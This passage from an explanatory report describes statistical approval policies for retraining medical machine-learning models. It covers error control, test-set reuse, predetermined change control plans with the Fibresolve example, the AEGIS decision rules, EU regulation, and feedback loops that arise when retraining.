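The rule also depends heavily on sensible margins. With a margin of 0.05, a company may give up five percentage points of sensitivity for a tiny gain in specificity, which few emergency doctors would think fair. Rare failures need much smaller margins. In the earlier example of a better model with a worse monitor, the share of cases in which an error got through rose from 0.10% to 0.40%. A gate that measured this share with a margin of five percentage points would have allowed that fourfold increase.

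### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six policies that a regulator or manufacturer might adopt:

- **Approve all** releases every candidate.
- **Compare with the last version** tests whether the candidate is acceptable compared with the version now in use. The test has at most a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable candidate.
- **Compare with the first version** applies the same test against the original model.
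- **Limit the number of bad approvals** compares the candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of mistakes.
- **Limit the ratio of bad approvals** makes the same comparisons but allows more mistakes if the model has clearly been improving.
- **Approve none** keeps the original model.

Under the two error-controlling policies, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. As long as the tests are correct, no approved version can be more than one margin below the best earlier one on any measure, so losses can't accumulate as they did in the example.

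The policies compare a candidate with earlier versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. They can approve a bad candidate only if it wrongly passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that is no higher than the error level of a single test, however many versions there are.

The policies test each candidate only on data collected after the company proposed it, since the company may have used any earlier data to train it. A candidate can wait several rounds while data accumulate. The policies check the results every round and divide the candidate's permitted error among these checks.

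### Spending an error budget

Even a good test is likely to approve an unacceptable update if a company submits enough of them. For example, if 24 unacceptable updates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

To control this, the fourth policy gives each candidate an error level α_t and requires the levels within a moving window of W rounds to add up to no more than a fixed budget α. The simulations used α = 0.2 and W = 15, so a company that spreads the budget evenly gives each candidate an error level of about 1.3%. When an old test leaves the window, its share of the budget becomes available again.

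The guarantee therefore applies to each window, not to the product's lifetime. A hospital that updates monthly would go through eight windows in ten years, and the policy would allow up to 1.6 bad approvals on average over that time. A window that never ended would give a lifetime guarantee, but the budget would gradually run out, and later candidates would have almost no chance of passing, however good they were.

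The fifth policy lets a company earn more budget. A version becomes a "benchmark" if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. The policy then limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals, because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models that were each acceptable compared with the other.

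### How the policies performed

The team ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 0.05 on both sensitivity and specificity. They simulated four kinds of developer:

- **Steady decline:** each candidate loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, over 200 rounds.
- **Rise and fall:** candidates improve for 15 rounds, then alternately get worse and better every ten rounds, for 100 rounds in all.
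- **Growing data:** the developer retrains the same kind of model on more and more data for 40 rounds.
- **Large gains:** each candidate is 0.04 better on both measures than the version in use, over 20 rounds.

An earlier preprint, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), gives the average results. The table shows sensitivity, and the results for specificity were similar. The first two columns are for the final version, and the last two are averages over all rounds, which are higher for policies that approve good updates early.

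| Policy | Steady decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Growing data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with last | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with first | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Limit number of bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Limit ratio of bad approvals | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
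| Approve none | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

The policy of comparing each candidate with the last version did badly under steady decline. It approved only about nine of nearly 200 candidates, but these lowered both measures by about 0.07. The error-controlling policies approved about one and lowered the measures by roughly 0.01. The team designed this simulation to cause bio-creep, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often it would. The team suggests it could happen without bad intentions, for example if a manufacturer kept removing inputs to make its model cheaper.

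Comparing with the first version worked well there because the first version was the best one. It did badly in the rise-and-fall simulation, where the first version was so poor that almost any update could beat it. It approved about 42 updates and averaged 6.3 bad approvals in the worst 15-round window. In the same simulation, comparing with the last version did slightly better than the error-controlling policies.

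When the candidates were mostly good, approving everything worked best. With growing data, every policy that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity between 0.952 and 0.958, but approving everything reached it sooner. The drawback of error control was therefore delay, and this also seems true of the large gains. Both versions of the paper report that final performance differed by 4% on average between comparing with the last version and limiting the ratio, but the preprint's table shows almost no difference (0.802 for both).

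A regulator doesn't know in advance which kind of developer it is dealing with, so the error-controlling policies are attractive. They avoided serious decline in all four simulations, whereas each simple policy that allowed updates did badly in at least one. The more complicated ratio policy added little. It gained extra budget only when models improved quickly, and even then its average was 0.004 higher.

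### When the population changes

All of these tests use recent patients to predict how two versions will compare on future ones. In an emergency department, a candidate trained mostly on winter visits might be better at ranking patients with breathing problems. It could pass a fair test in February and then be worse than the old version from April onwards.

Feng and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients from changes in which updates are acceptable. If the patients change but the better version of the model stays better, a policy can still control its errors with tests that combine results from different periods. If the better version keeps changing, it is no longer clear what counts as a bad approval, because the judgment may change from one month to the next.

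One simulation used models whose performance rose and fell in cycles. Every candidate was worse on average than the version in use. When the candidate's cycle coincided with that of the version in use, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals almost never approved an update. When the cycles were half a period apart, the candidate was sometimes temporarily better, and the policy approved an average of 0.82 updates per run. Average sensitivity under the policy was then 0.687, compared with 0.712 for the unchanged model. The gap was much larger in the final round, 0.633 compared with 0.773, but that round came at a good point in the unchanged model's cycle.

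They recommend tracking the scores of all proposed models over time and using these policies only if the ranking is reasonably stable. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that their method controls errors only if the data distribution stays the same throughout. Feng, in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms*, calls this unlikely in practice. The limitation is awkward because the guarantee fails under drift, which is the main reason to retrain.

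Two responses to the bio-creep study in the same journal raised difficulties with real-world use. One came from four FDA statisticians (Pennello, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021, *Discussion on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*) and the other from the statistician Sherri Rose. In *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software”*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) agreed that their work needs "substantial extensions" before anyone can tell whether automatic approval is safe. They added that harmless-looking policies can allow bio-creep even when the data never change.

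Three of the FDA statisticians later worked on one of the practical difficulties, which is that a hospital may update its test set along with its model. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the model may be better or the new test cases may be easier. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, separate the two by running the old model on the new cases:

learning = new model on new cases − old model on new cases

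potential = old model on old cases − old model on new cases

The change in the reported score after an update equals learning minus potential. Learning is the new model's score on the new cases minus the old model's score on the same cases. Potential is the old model's score on the previous test set minus its score on the new cases. If both models score 0.8 on the new cases, learning is zero and any improvement in the reported score comes from easier cases. A third measure, retention, averages the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with less weight on older ones.

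These measures were tested on X-ray models while the mix of images changed from step to step. In one experiment, the highest score came at the step with the lowest potential, so it was probably due more to easier images than to a better model. In another, with all but the last layer frozen, retention stayed steady, but learning never kept up with potential and the score declined, which an approval test based only on retention would not have detected.

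### What new test cases cost

Collecting new test cases for every candidate is the simplest way to keep the tests valid, but it can require many patients. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree on 10% of seriously ill patients. To show that sensitivity has fallen by less than 0.05, with a 5% error level and an 80% chance of success, the hospital needs about 250 seriously ill patients. If one visit in ten involves a seriously ill patient, it needs about 2,500 visits with known outcomes.

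Stricter tests require more patients. At an error level of 1.3%, the hospital needs about 375 seriously ill patients. With a margin of 0.01 and the original error level, it needs about 6,200. It also has to show that something has improved, and detecting a rise of 0.0125 in specificity at the same rate of disagreement takes about 4,000 well patients.

The FDA project page *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* acknowledges that a new dataset for each change may be impractical, especially if most changes are small or come in quick succession. In *Working Out The Riddles Of Adaptive Machine Learning*, Borfitz (2019) reports a talk by the FDA's Alexej Gossmann, who said that medicine has few high-quality datasets with reliable correct answers. Developers are therefore tempted to reuse the same test set.

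### How candidates come to fit a reused test set

Any test set contains accidental patterns. For example, most of the patients over 80 in a set of 500 may happen to have gone home. A candidate that ranks patients over 80 slightly lower will then do better on these 500 cases but not on new ones. If the developers keep the changes that pass and drop the ones that fail, their model will gradually fit these accidental patterns, even if they never see the test data.

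Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned only whether each candidate had passed. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer made 50 changes to the weights of irrelevant inputs, testing each on the same 100 cases at a 10% error level, and kept going in any direction that passed. In 75% of runs, at least one inferior version passed. By the end, the tests indicated that AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

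A bad model can easily pass one of 50 tests at a 10% error level even with new data each time, so reuse of the test set was not the only cause of bad approvals. The remedy deals with both problems by correcting for every test that could occur. If the developer learns only "approved" or "denied", the possible histories form a tree that branches in two after each test. For 15 updates, the tree contains 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. The candidate model at each point depends on the test set only through the earlier answers, so a correction for the whole tree is valid whatever the developer does.

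Dividing a 10% error budget equally among 32,767 tests would allow each about a three-in-a-million chance of error, and few good updates would pass. Feng and colleagues instead reassign each approved candidate's share to later tests. This is safe because the budget limits the chance of making even one mistake. A correct approval uses up none of that chance, and after a wrong one, the mistake has already happened. The researchers also use less of the budget by accounting for how similar successive models are.

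With 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved two updates on average. Passing on the shares raised this to 4.5, and the best version of the method approved 5.5. The final models had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division. The methods ranked in the same order for models that predicted dangerously low blood pressure from intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller.

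An older remedy, which Gossmann described in his talk, adds random noise to the reported results to hide quirks of the particular test set. Feng and colleagues consider it impractical for many medical uses because it needs either very large test sets or a lot of noise.

### Hundreds of updates on one test set

The problem has become more pressing as AI agents propose changes to models and software much faster than people do. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the yes-or-no approach to long runs with several candidates per round. Their method, REUSE, gives each candidate in round t, after p earlier approvals, an error level of

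δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where K is the number of candidates per round and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p approvals could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The total over all possible histories is at most α.

The significance level falls extremely quickly, but the evidence required for approval grows much more slowly. Suppose the emergency department tests one candidate a month with a total error budget of 5%. The first candidate is tested at a level of 1.25%. After two years and five approvals, the next is tested at about four in 100 billion. If two versions differ on 10% of 10,000 test cases, the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect rises from about 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. An already good model may not have room for an improvement that large.

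Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task of classifying forest types from map data. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the run 30 times. These are the results with a reused test set of 2,000 cases:

| Rule | Approvals per run | False approvals in 30 runs | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the best-scoring candidate | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
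| Divide the error budget equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The second rule is modelled on SGM, a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues. REUSE probably did better because it uses more of its budget in the first few rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. With 10,000 test cases, the gap almost disappeared, at 6.90 points for equal division and 7.19 for REUSE.

Although nearly a fifth of its approvals were false, approving the best-scoring candidate produced a final model about as good as REUSE's. A few false approvals may matter little in an offline search that soon recovers, but in a hospital each one would leave patients depending for a time on a version no better, and possibly worse, than the one it replaced.

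It is also uncertain how much harm reusing a test set does in ordinary development. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that developers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet set, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. By contrast, *TAME* (2026) cites a system that uses a language model to improve prompts. Its accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the examples used for selection than on test examples. A test set of a few hundred patients offers much less protection than one of tens of thousands of images, because chance differences between models are larger in smaller sets.

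Reusing a test set is riskier when developers get more detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the test-set size needed for valid reuse can rise steeply with the number of criteria a benchmark reports. A hospital that wants to protect every group of patients has to check each group separately, but telling the developers each group's score reveals more about the test set. The hospital can reveal less by checking every group and returning a single decision.

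*TAME* proposes a compromise between permanent reuse and constant replacement, which is to replace the test set after a fixed number of approvals. With n cases in each of K categories, up to T rounds, m models tested per round and k approvals before replacement, every estimate is within

√[(k ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / (2n)]

of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. For one category of 10,000 cases, 24 rounds, two models per round and 95% confidence, the error is at most 3.4 percentage points if the hospital replaces the set after five approvals and 2.3 if it does so after every approval. Rejected candidates cost much less because they leave the current version unchanged.

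### Methods that need no new patients

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asks what a developer can do with only the labelled cases it already has. If a developer tries many changes and keeps whichever scores best, the winning score is partly luck. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted this way brought no improvement on separate data. That share was 38% to 64% when the measured gain was half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% when it was above two points.

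The BRIDGE gate divides the cases into three parts, chooses an update on two and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. The gate lowered the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection, and from 20.0% to none in the clinical tasks. But Sunaryono tested separate decisions, mostly about new thresholds and combinations of models, rather than a long series of retrained versions. The statistical limit applies to the average over many tasks, so a hospital cannot use it to predict how its model will perform after 50 updates.

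If developers can simulate test cases, they can easily produce new ones for every candidate. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) did this in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* for AI agents that analyse experiments, such as studies of whether two drug products deliver the same dose. They simulated studies in which the products were not equivalent and counted how often each new version of the agent wrongly declared that they were. The r-th update receives an error level proportional to 1/r². These levels never add up to more than a fixed total, so the guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime without a window. The error level for each update still shrinks, but developers can compensate by simulating more studies, and the number they need grows only with the logarithm of r.

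The target was an error rate of at most 5%. Without validation, error rates reached 9.8% for the drug studies and 18.3% for a second agent that decided whether to launch new features in a shopping app. With validation, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with an ideal choice of updates. These updates changed settings and decision rules rather than weights, but the test does not depend on what an update changes.

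Nobody can simulate an emergency department's patients for next winter well enough to know which ones will need intensive care. The department has to collect real outcomes, so its error budget remains tied to the number of patients. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that their two error-controlling policies can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in the model's average performance over time. They suggest, as one option, that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. The hospital could then save its largest set of unused cases for that review and compare the current model with the original and with every version approved since.

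## Medical devices with pre-authorised updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon designed their approval policies for companies that update medical software under a plan agreed with the regulator in advance. These plans, called predetermined change control plans, have had a legal basis in the United States since 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it wants to make to a device and the tests each new version must pass. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that complies with it without applying again.

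The plan limits the kinds of change and the measured performance of each candidate model, but not its weights. The regulator doesn't normally review a candidate before release, so patients depend on tests that the manufacturer and regulator may have agreed on years earlier.

### From the 2019 proposal to the 2026 international document

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining often counts as such a change. When the FDA published its 2019 discussion paper, the machine-learning software it had authorised was typically locked. The agency proposed change plans to let such software improve, and warned that it might need new legal powers. Congress granted them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

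The FDA later gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which followed a draft from April 2023. The agency issued a new edition in August 2025. The new edition's recommendations, which are not binding, cover all three main routes to market, including those for devices that resemble existing ones and for high-risk devices that need full approval.

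In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published common principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They restrict plans to changes within a device's original intended use. The FDA's 2019 paper had discussed a wider range of changes, including turning a diagnostic aid into a device that gives a definitive diagnosis. Under the IMDRF principles, a manufacturer could retrain a model on newer data from patients the device's authorisation already covers, but would need a new application for a new medical purpose. The principles don't bind any country, and some regulators don't accept plans.

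### What a plan contains

Suppose the company that sells the emergency department's triage model wants permission to retrain it every month and later to add blood-test results. Its plan would have three parts, which are easiest to follow using the IMDRF's names.

In the Description of Changes, the company lists each change, the reason for it and its limits. It might allow retraining on visits from the past two years and name the blood tests it may add. An entry such as "improvements to the algorithm" would be too vague for the regulator to judge whether the device would stay safe.

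In the Change Plan, the company sets out how it will test each change, which data it will use and what result counts as a pass. The IMDRF recommends criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The company also explains how it will install updates and tell users about them.

The choice of criteria matters most. If the plan required only better overall accuracy, the March candidate would pass and go into use without another review, even though it is less accurate for untested patients. The regulator has its best chance to prevent this when it reads the plan.

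In the Impact Assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others. For example, adding blood tests might be safe at first, but later retraining could make the model rely on them more heavily. The IMDRF also wants manufacturers to monitor the cumulative effect of changes after release, since a series of small updates can slowly make a device worse.

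### Automatic, manual and local updates

Software can install an update automatically, or the plan can require someone at the manufacturer or the hospital to review it first. The tests can be the same in both cases. Reviewers may notice problems the tests missed, but the review slows the update and may become a formality if hospitals receive updates every month.

A global update gives every customer the same new version. A local update adapts the software to one hospital or even one patient, so different users have different models. The IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider how the two interact. For example, a global update might undo a local adjustment. Some countries may not allow local updates.

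Local updates also need much more test data. In the earlier example, it took about 2,500 emergency visits to show that sensitivity had fallen by less than five percentage points. If 40 hospitals each had their own version, they would together need about 100,000 visits with known outcomes for every round of updates, while a shared version could be tested on a pooled sample of 2,500. But pooling can hide a drop in performance at one hospital, and retraining for new hospitals can lower accuracy at the original one.

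### Failed candidates and changes outside the plan

The manufacturer must not release a candidate update that fails any of its criteria. The IMDRF expects the plan to include a mechanism that blocks the release and a procedure for recording and handling the failure. The records also show how many attempts came before a pass, which affects how strong the evidence from that pass is.

A manufacturer with an authorised plan still has to review, approve and document every change under its quality system. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use, it has to submit a new application. In a clearance letter for one such device, the FDA (2025) warns that failing to submit one would make the product legally adulterated and misbranded. Revising the plan itself will usually need a new authorisation, although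 some countries may allow minor edits without one.

### Fibresolve's second version

The device in that letter was Fibresolve, software that analyses chest CT scans, made by the Californian company Imvaria. It helps specialists recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF, and doctors sometimes have to remove lung tissue to be sure. Fibresolve reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

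The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data and add inputs, as long as the software still uses the CT scan. The FDA (2025) received the application on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the first update under the plan. It describes the plan as part of the original 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's documents show that Imvaria added it later. Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote the paper.

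Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network, a vision transformer, which relates each part of the scan to every other part. This network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The system combines the outputs of the two networks. If any of the three patient values is missing, it uses version 1 instead.

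Imvaria trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one, with no data from Fibresolve's use in hospitals, so this was not continual retraining. The case shows how a plan can govern an update, but not how one would work for a model that learns from data collected while it is in use.

For the test, Imvaria used 300 patients from two US centres, none of whom were in the training data. Surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases. However, Imvaria had already tested version 1 on the same patients, so they were not new to the developers. Reusing them once probably did little harm, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues recommend testing later revisions on a fixed set of known cases too, because it is efficient, and this would bring back the problems of a reused test set.

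Version 2 had to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both, with a margin of ten percentage points. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| All 300 | Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
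| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

Version 2 met the non-inferiority requirement easily. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points for sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 for specificity. Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. Given the totals, version 2 must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones.

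The thin-slice results matter more than the overall ones because Fibresolve's label permits only scans with slices of 3 mm or less. On those scans, the confidence interval for version 2's specificity ran from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the study did not show that specificity exceeds 80% in permitted use. The update still passed because the requirement applied to the results from all 300 patients.

Version 1 had the same weakness. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA disagreed with the original study's endpoints, which compared sensitivity with that of a cautious expert panel and specificity with a fixed 80%. It concluded that the device offered a "small probable benefit". The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so the FDA also required a new study on modern ones. Version 2 was tested on the same old scans, so that test did not resolve the uncertainty about how the device performs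 on modern scans.

The design does protect patients with missing measurements. Of the 300 patients, 29 had no recorded lung capacity, and the system gave them the same answer version 1 would have given. Unlike the triage model, Fibresolve doesn't rank patients against each other, so better information about one patient cannot move another down a list.

The main safeguard in use is a group of specialists who compare Fibresolve's output with the patient's history and other tests. Their check doesn't rely on the model's internal values, so the update doesn't invalidate it as it might invalidate a probe. But version 2 uses some of the same facts as the specialists, so a misleading lung-capacity measurement that points towards IPF could now influence both them and the software. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than before.

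Later versions will need closer scrutiny because, for changes of architecture, the FDA's summary of the plan describes a comparison with "the prior version". If Imvaria compares version 3 only with version 2, and so on, sensitivity could fall by several points at each update, down to the 30% minimum.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have followed Imvaria. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had such a plan.

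*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of those 43 plans publicly disclosed a list of changes, 83% a protocol for making them, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The most common way to notify users was to change the label or instructions, which 70% of the notification plans included. Only 30% included writing to users directly, so a doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not notice that the model has changed.

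These percentages count any mention of an element in a public document, even one too brief to be useful. A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, looked more closely at 34 radiology devices with plans. Their documentation scored an average of 5 out of 8, with scores ranging from 0 to 8. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals and outside researchers cannot check. The preprint also suggests that uptake is growing, since 22 of the 34 devices received clearance in 2025.

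### AEGIS: turning a plan into decisions

Even with a detailed plan, a manufacturer must still decide, for example, how much drift is cause for concern and what to do with a candidate model that is only slightly worse. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, propose a system that makes these decisions by fixed rules. It keeps an unchanging "golden" test set that is never used for training. It uses each new batch of data first to test models under current conditions, then adds the batch to the training set.

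After each retraining, the system makes one of four decisions about the candidate. In the team's sepsis test, the rules applied in this order:

1. **Reject** if sensitivity on the golden set is below 65%.
2. **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 66%, if specificity is below 60%, or if sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first model's.
3. **Conditional approval**, with extra monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70.
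4. **Approve** otherwise.

The drift score reflects how many of 34 inputs have changed in distribution. A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the new data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The system can therefore approve a candidate and raise the alarm about the version it would replace at the same time. It can also reject the candidate and raise the alarm, in which case the hospital has no version it can trust and must have a fallback.

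The team first tested the rules on a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in records from intensive care. Rounds 1 to 5 used ordinary data from one hospital and ended in approval. For the remaining rounds, the researchers chose or altered the data to provoke particular decisions:

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
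| 0 | Initial model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.00 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Normal batch, contaminated training set | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.00 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Normal batch | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

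The system caught the disastrous candidate in round 10. AUROC would have missed it, since the score had only fallen from 0.922 at the start to 0.912. But the system also approved the round 8 candidate, even though it was less sensitive than the one just sent for clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that without the alarm channel, the rules would have sent the round 8 candidate for review as well. They argue that a risk to the current version strengthens the case for replacing it. That is reasonable only if the replacement copes better with the changed data, and a fixed golden set can't show whether it does.

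A different gap appeared in round 9, when the system approved a candidate whose false-positive rate was 14.4%, up from 6.7% for the first model. The system compared only the candidate's sensitivity with the first model's, and the 60% minimum for specificity was too low to catch the increase. A ward using the candidate would have received about twice as many false alarms as with the first model.

The researchers also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. With 500 or more patients per batch, the score crossed the 0.30 threshold every time for the second hospital and never for the first. It detected the change in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in none of the batches of 100. The average score for the same change rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, because larger batches make small differences easier to detect. A threshold therefore only makes sense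 for a stated batch size. Even with 1,000 patients, the score never reached the 0.90 alarm level, so a hospital could start treating a quite different population without setting off that part of the alarm.

In a second test, a model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and the data shifted between patients scanned before surgery and patients scanned after treatment. The test used the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's exactly. The seventh version scored 0.742 on the golden set and went into use. The system treats the golden set as decisive, so it rejected the next five versions, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723 on it, although scores on the incoming scans had risen from 0.892 to as high as 0.931. The model may have been getting better on the newer kind of patient and worse on an older kind, or the new scans may have been easier.

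With a slightly more lenient tolerance of about 0.019, the system would have approved all five versions, because it compares each version with the last one it approved. Their combined loss would have been 0.044.

Afdideh and colleagues present all the thresholds as illustrative and used neither model on patients. They leave concept drift for future work because the drift score uses only the inputs.

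### Europe's two routes

European manufacturers do not yet have a working equivalent of the American plans. But under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not require a new assessment under the Act if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

The exception covers only the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that the Act supplements the Medical Device Regulation and does not replace it. A retrained model could therefore qualify for the exception and still need a new assessment as a medical device. It is unclear how far a change can go before it counts as a "substantial modification". Manufacturers will not need the exception before August 2028, because an amending regulation adopted in July 2026 delayed the Act's high-risk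 requirements until then. The amending regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of those requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans to the Medical Device Regulation. A manufacturer would submit its plan with the device and could then make the listed changes without a new assessment. As of 26 August 2026, a European Parliament committee had produced a draft report with amendments, but lawmakers had not adopted the reform (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*).

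### Faster updates, but only foreseeable ones

Supporters of change plans mainly want to save time. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, point out that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. Such a delay could be a serious problem for a model like the Perth admission forecast, which was much less accurate when retrained yearly than when retrained monthly.

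A plan takes extra work to write and review, so the saving comes later. The IMDRF suggests that companies worried about a delayed launch submit the plan with their first change instead of with the original device. Imvaria added its plan after launch, and the FDA took a little over four months to clear it. If Imvaria made only one update, the plan might have saved little compared with an ordinary application. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity", but they counted plans and did not measure whether devices with plans improved faster or more safely.

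Freyer and colleagues support change plans but object that they cover only changes a manufacturer can predict when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot predict them. They add that, in the US, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. A plan cannot cover a model that adapts in an open-ended way, and manufacturers who want to avoid repeated assessments often sell a locked model instead. Only one in twenty recent US devices has a plan, so most manufacturers still need a new application for any significant retraining.

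This objection is stronger for some changes than for others. Nobody writing a plan in 2019 could have foreseen COVID-19, but a plan could have allowed monthly retraining on recent patients, whatever the reason for the drift. A manufacturer has to foresee how the model will change, but not why. A useful new input or a better kind of network would be much harder to foresee, although Imvaria foresaw both in general terms.

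The acceptance criteria can be harder to write in advance than the list of changes. The model that handles the new patients best might fail on a test set from before the pandemic, as the brain-tumour model may have done on the golden set. If the plan lets the manufacturer replace the test set, the regulator has to trust the manufacturer's choice of new cases.

Khan and Saeed note that when a manufacturer builds a medical product on another company's general-purpose model, the supplier may retrain the model and change the product's behaviour without any action by the product's users. The manufacturer can promise in its plan to test each new version before switching to it, but it can keep that promise only if the supplier lets it use the old version until testing is finished.

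## Hospital prediction models made worse by retraining

A change plan can let a manufacturer retrain a model every month on recent patients, but retraining on the newest records can make it worse in two ways. Doctors may have acted on the model's warnings and changed the outcomes it now learns from. Or the records may come from new hospitals, and training on them can displace what the model learned about the original hospital. In both cases, the retrained model can look better on the newest data even when it has become worse.

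### When treatment changes the training data

Suppose the emergency department sees 100 patients a month with the same high-risk measurements, and 50 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. The model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and treatment prevents 40 of the 50 cases. The month's records then show that 10 of the 100 patients deteriorated.

If the hospital retrains the model on that month's data alone, the new version predicts a 10% risk for patients with these measurements. The hospital sends alerts only for risks of 20% or more, so the alerts for these patients stop, doctors no longer treat them early, and the 50 cases return.

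| | Original model | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the model predicts | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Patients flagged | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 10 | 50 | 10 |

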